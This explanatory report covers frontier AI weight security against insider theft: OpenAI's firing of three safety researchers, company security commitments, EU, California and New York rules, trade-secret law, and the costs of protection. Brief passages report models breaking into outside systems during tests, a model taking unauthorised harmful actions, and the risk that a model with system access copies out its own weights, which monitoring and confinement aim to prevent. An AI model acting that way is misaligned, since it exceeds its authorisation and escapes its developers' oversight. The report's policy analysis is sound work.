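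Critics say monitoring slows research and damages trust. Among the SL4 and SL5 measures, RAND's experts disagreed most about those likely to significantly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. A researcher who has to explain every large download may stop trying experiments that are unlikely to work, some of which would have been valuable.

How intrusive monitoring has to be depends on what the company is protecting. Weights are large files on a limited number of machines, so a company can mostly protect them by monitoring those machines. But employees can pass on know-how in conversation, so a company that tries to detect such leaks will end up examining whom its employees talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting know-how against the most capable states could require restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

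Some of those conversations may be about safety. In June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company workers wrote that, without effective government oversight of these companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable", as Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reports. They said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone but the companies.

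Employees' warnings can also improve security. According to a letter from members of Congress, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. If monitoring employees makes them afraid to raise such problems, the company loses information that its logs can't provide.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

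At the start of October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

On 1 September, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. They wanted to see messages to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They found that some of the researchers had set these chats to delete themselves on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week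 later OpenAI fired all three.

OpenAI says it did not dismiss the three researchers for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said each had broken its policies more than once, and the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a later statement, quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026), it referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It has not publicly said what information they mishandled. A spokeswoman said Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

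The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sending it. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood's outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Greenblatt, who helped METR with that investigation, denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

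Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had needed the access for earlier work, and says she asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. If Wang's account is right, OpenAI had left in place the kind of outdated permission that RAND tells companies to remove at SL2.

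If one of the researchers had passed on Astra's internal design, that could count as a leak of a model artifact. OpenAI has not published evidence that any of them did, and nobody has accused them of taking weights. The researchers, for their part, have not proved that OpenAI fired them for their views on safety. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish its evidence, but outsiders cannot check its account without it.

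The disappearing messages are weak evidence either way. They could have hidden a leak, but Korbak says using them is basic security practice in Silicon Valley. If nine in ten leakers and five in ten honest people used them, learning that someone uses them would multiply the odds that the person is a leaker by only 1.8. The missing messages also make it harder for OpenAI to prove a leak from the chats, and for the researchers to disprove one.

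The dismissals may discourage people from speaking up even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. He isn't a neutral witness, but the fear would be reasonable, since employees can't avoid repeating a violation that the company hasn't explained. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI also fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak in 2024. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

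Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives have asked OpenAI what the three employees shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted answers by 13 November.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers asked OpenAI in an open letter to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. In a later example of such a rule, Anthropic is giving METR's staff access similar to an employee's and has told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures. With a rule like this, safety researchers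 can talk to evaluators without guessing what is forbidden, and investigators who suspect a leak have a definite standard to check against.

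## How much protection companies and laws require

Each AI company decides for itself which thieves its security should stop. The European Union and California now require the largest developers to write down how they protect their weights, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires a particular RAND security level. American trade-secret law also requires some security, but only as a condition for suing after a theft.

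### What Anthropic promises

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to adopt stricter safeguards, including some against the theft of weights, if a model passed a certain level of capability. AI Safety Level 3 is one such set of safeguards. At first, it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it had to protect against. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

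Anthropic called the revision minor, but it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers Level 3 covers. These are the insiders who matter most for weights, because the company counts anyone who has or can request access to the weights as sophisticated. That would usually include a senior member of the research team, RAND's example of an insider at SL3. So Anthropic's Level 3 does not promise to stop one of the attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop.

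In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around public roadmaps of its safety goals and regular risk reports. In April it added that it remained free to pause development even when the policy did not require a pause.

Anthropic has since sped up its security work. In August, after its models broke into outside systems during tests, it announced that it was giving fewer people and programs access to the weights and blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said it would postpone training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has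 built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. These steps should make theft by insiders harder, but Anthropic has not said that its promise covers sophisticated insiders again.

### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two thresholds, High and Critical, for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. A model that reaches High needs security controls against "external and internal adversaries". These controls include least privilege, multi-person approval of changes to critical infrastructure, and outside audits. The framework does not specify what level of insider skill or access the controls should withstand.

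For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet worked out what those would be.

OpenAI had to do so in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that its Astra model had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced stronger protection and encryption for weights, and a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework and was reducing standing privileges in its research systems.

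On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two ways the model could cause severe cyber harm: misuse by malicious users and unauthorised harmful actions by the model itself. It does not list theft of the weights, although a thief running his own copy would escape the monitoring meant to catch malicious users. None of the three announcements identifies the thieves that the stronger protection is meant to stop.

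OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), written largely to satisfy regulators, gives the most concrete account of the company's defences against its own staff. OpenAI screens employees and contractors, trains them, and watches for unusual activity. It encrypts unreleased weights, requires more than one person to approve access, and limits how fast anyone can extract data through interfaces connected to the weights. Again, the document does not specify what grade of attacker these measures are meant to stop.

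### Google DeepMind and RAND's levels

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, ties its security recommendations to RAND's scale. It recommends security broadly in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate such research.

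For a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, Google could meet the recommendation without any defence designed against its own staff, because RAND's scale leaves out insiders below SL3. Google may well have such defences anyway, since Linwei Ding's indictment describes several general controls on its employees. Google also argues that one company's security achieves much less if its competitors do not match it.

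| Company | Attackers its documents name | Position on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Under the 2025 standard, mainly criminals, corporate spies and ordinary employees | Excludes sophisticated and state-compromised insiders |
| OpenAI | "External and internal adversaries" | Includes them, without stating their skill or access |
| Google DeepMind | Those at the RAND level it recommends for each capability | Leaves them out at SL2 and includes them from SL3 |

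OpenAI's promise looks broader than Anthropic's, perhaps only because it is vaguer. Anthropic names the people it can't stop, which gives outsiders something to check. OpenAI promises protection against "internal adversaries", and almost any set of controls offers some of that.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

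A code of practice published in July 2025 explains what "adequate" means. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, each company defines a security goal, stating which attackers its measures should stop. The goal must include insider threats as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. The company must keep a register of every device and place that holds its unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, restrict and review access to them, and run background checks on people who have access or might reasonably get it. It can replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same purpose.

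OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the company's security measures under four headings that closely follow the code's. Both documents put the confinement of AI models under insider threats, because a model with access to a company's systems could copy out its own weights. Some controls, such as limits on outgoing data, work against both models and people.

The code therefore requires a company's security goal to mention insiders, but it doesn't specify how capable an insider the company has to stop. A company could arguably comply by stopping careless or unskilled employees while admitting that a senior researcher could get through. The most important open question about the code's effect on insider theft is whether the Commission would accept that.

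### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

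The law thus requires companies to describe their defences against insiders but sets no minimum for them. It works by making a company's promises enforceable, which also gives the company a reason to promise less, because a framework with few specific commitments is easier to comply with than a detailed one.

"Unreleased" presumably means weights the developer has not published. If it meant the weights of models not yet on sale, the law would not cover most of the weights worth stealing, since customers can already use those models through an API.

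New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have required a report within 72 hours of a theft of weights, if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after agreeing to amendments that brought much of it close to California's law. The amended Act keeps the 72-hour deadline and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

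Suppose an engineer copies a frontier model's weights, keeps them at home, and is caught a month later. The European code gives a company five days after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include the removal of weights, to report it to the EU's AI Office. California gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. Nobody has been hurt in this case, so the company would probably not report it to California. The European report would go to officials, not the public. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to learn from these rules how often employees steal weights.

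According to Mathur, Amodei wants Congress to go further and has proposed that companies assess security risks before they start training a new frontier model, and that regulators be able to block training or release if the risks are unacceptable. If adopted, this would finally impose a security requirement at the point when the weights are created.

### What trade-secret law can recover

The main American statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, lets owners sue in federal court. It protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Courts consider measures such as passwords, confidentiality agreements and limits on who can read the files. Measures can be reasonable even if they fail, since otherwise no victim of theft could sue. This is why Ding's indictment described Google's login rules and device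 checks even though they hadn't stopped him.

A company with ordinary access controls would probably pass the reasonable-measures test after a theft by an insider. Its case would be weaker if it had left the weights in a public folder. A brief exposure would not necessarily end the protection, especially if the owner corrected the mistake and few people noticed. But after three years, about as long as Microsoft's storage token was public, a defendant would have a fairly strong argument that the owner had not taken reasonable measures. A defendant who merely followed a public link might also deny using the "improper means" that the statute requires.

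If the owner wins, the court can order the thief to stop using the secret and to return or destroy it. It can award damages for the owner's loss and the thief's gain, and add up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. In extraordinary cases, a judge can have the material seized before the defendant knows about the lawsuit. But a judge cannot bar an engineer from a new job merely because of what she knows.

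These remedies work best against a rival company that has money, operates in the United States and is still using the files. An individual can rarely pay what a model cost to train. Xuechen Li had sold about $7 million of shares before xAI sued him, but that would cover only 9 per cent of GPT-4's reported $78 million training cost. A rival that hired the thief may owe nothing if it neither knew nor had reason to know of the theft, and xAI's claim against OpenAI failed for lack of evidence that OpenAI knew or should have known. A foreign government running a stolen copy in secret can ignore a US court.

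Publishing a stolen model can end its trade-secret protection, because information that everyone has is no longer secret. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned an order against a man who had republished a program for decrypting DVDs, because many websites had already copied it. The owner of a leaked model could still sue whoever leaked it, but could not expect to recover the copies through trade-secret law.

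Criminal law also punishes the theft of trade secrets with up to ten years in prison. Ding received just under a year on seven counts, which suggests that actual sentences can be much lighter.

The same federal statute protects employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. California's law also protects employees responsible for managing the most severe safety risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company. Neither law protects disclosures to journalists. An engineer who gives a newspaper a report of a failed safety test may not be stealing a model, but she takes a much greater legal risk than one who gives it to the attorney general.

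### Whether a theft would harm outsiders

None of these rules clearly requires a company to stop a senior researcher from taking the weights. The argument that companies should be able to do so, with protection at SL3 or above, rests on four claims: a theft would harm people outside the company, insiders can commit one, present controls would not stop them, and better protection is worth its cost.

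The first claim matters because a company already has a motive to prevent its own losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that better security costs $200 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a theft by 4 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the security saves it an average of 0.04 × $2 billion = $80 million a year, so the company would reasonably decline to buy it. If a theft would also cost everyone else $10 billion, the average total saving rises to $480 million a year, which is more than the security costs. The company would still decline unless a law, a customer or its leaders' consciences made it count other people's losses.

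One objection is that a stolen model gives the thief very little, because rivals soon build their own. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. Better methods also make it cheaper to build a comparable model. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a model that required $100 million of computation would cost about $35 million a year later.

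But six months can matter a lot. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company is giving access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and then to defenders, so that they can fix such flaws before attackers have similar tools. Theft of the weights would leave them less time to do this. An insider who stays at the company can steal the next model too, so the rival who receives the copies never has to fall behind.

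Another objection is that anyone can already download capable open models. The European code accepts this in part, since its security duties don't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are public. That seems right, because stealing such a model would let the thief do little that they couldn't do already. But the objection doesn't apply to models far ahead of every open one, which are the models for which people propose SL3. It also suggests that protection should relax as a model ages, which would save money.

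Google's point about competitors is harder to answer. If three companies have equally dangerous models and one guards its weights badly, a thief will target that company. Security at the other two then protects their own business more than the public. This is a good argument for a common legal minimum, but it gives companies less reason to wait for one before acting, because models are rarely equally dangerous and someone has to show that the measures are practical.

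### Whether insiders could and would do it

There is no confirmed public case of an employee stealing a frontier model's weights. A sceptic could argue that if such thefts are very rare, protecting against them might not be worth the cost, even if a single theft would cause an enormous loss.

The public record can't settle how often insiders would try to steal a model, so any estimate is little better than a guess. California's reporting rule won't improve the record much. There is strong evidence that an insider could steal one. Ding spent almost a year uploading files before Google noticed, and Miqu leaked through somebody who had been trusted with a copy. An intelligence service that wanted the weights could also recruit an employee who would not otherwise have thought of stealing them.

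The claim that present controls would not stop sophisticated insiders is the one most likely to go out of date. Anthropic conceded in August 2026 that no leading developer, itself included, could yet stop them. Since then it has built its restricted clusters, and OpenAI has tightened its research systems. Defenders of the companies could fairly say that critics are describing security as it was in summer 2026. But no outsider has published a test of whether an authorised researcher could now remove the weights, so Anthropic's concession remains the best evidence available.

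Even if all this is true, SL3 might not stop an insider. RAND's levels describe what a system should achieve, and its experts disagreed about how much the SL3 measures would accomplish. But the argument holds even if their effect is uncertain, because a cut of 4 percentage points was enough in the example above.

### Whether the cost is worth paying

Tight security slows research. OpenAI said its stricter standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring alone adds about 20 per cent to the computation used when the monitored models run. This burden came mostly from confining the models themselves, so it is only a rough guide to the burden of stopping human thieves, though some controls do both.

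Anthropic's six-week delay gives another rough measure. It is about 12 per cent of a twelve-month lead over Chinese developers, or 23 per cent of a six-month lead. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, a company that cared only about the lead should accept the delay if it lowered the chance of a theft by more than 12 to 23 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from six weeks' work. This calculation understates the delay's value because the six weeks also went towards making the models safer, and the protection should last for more than one model. But it also overstates the loss from a theft, because stolen weights don't give the thief the know-how to build a successor.

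The burden of protection depends heavily on the level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied know-how, which is harder to protect than weights, but still judged that their third level (SL3), with formal insider-threat programmes and separated networks, was probably "achievable within recognizable corporate structures". Their fourth and fifth levels could involve government-standard vetting and shielded buildings, and some measures might be impossible without a government's help. The case for SL3 is therefore much stronger than the case for going above it. A company that restricts copying to 20 people inconveniences its other researchers, but it doesn't have to investigate their private lives.

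The most serious objection seems to be that secrecy protects a company from criticism as well as theft. A firm that treats every disclosure as a leak can hide a failed safety test, and its staff may stop reporting problems, which Tomek Korbak says has happened at OpenAI. Public documents are only a partial remedy, because California lets developers redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets and security, and the developer initially decides what to remove.

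Companies can reduce this problem without weakening protection of the weights. In March 2026 Anthropic published a new policy against retaliation, which gives employees more ways to report breaches of its safety policy and lets them ask about possible breaches informally. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's board, the power to request external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Amodei has proposed that the law require companies to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

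An evaluator can read test results, question staff and run the model without receiving a copy of the weights. She would still be one more insider who might steal them, and a spy might apply for her job. But if she works through the same restricted interfaces as the researchers, she adds little risk of theft, and she can report things the company would prefer to keep private.
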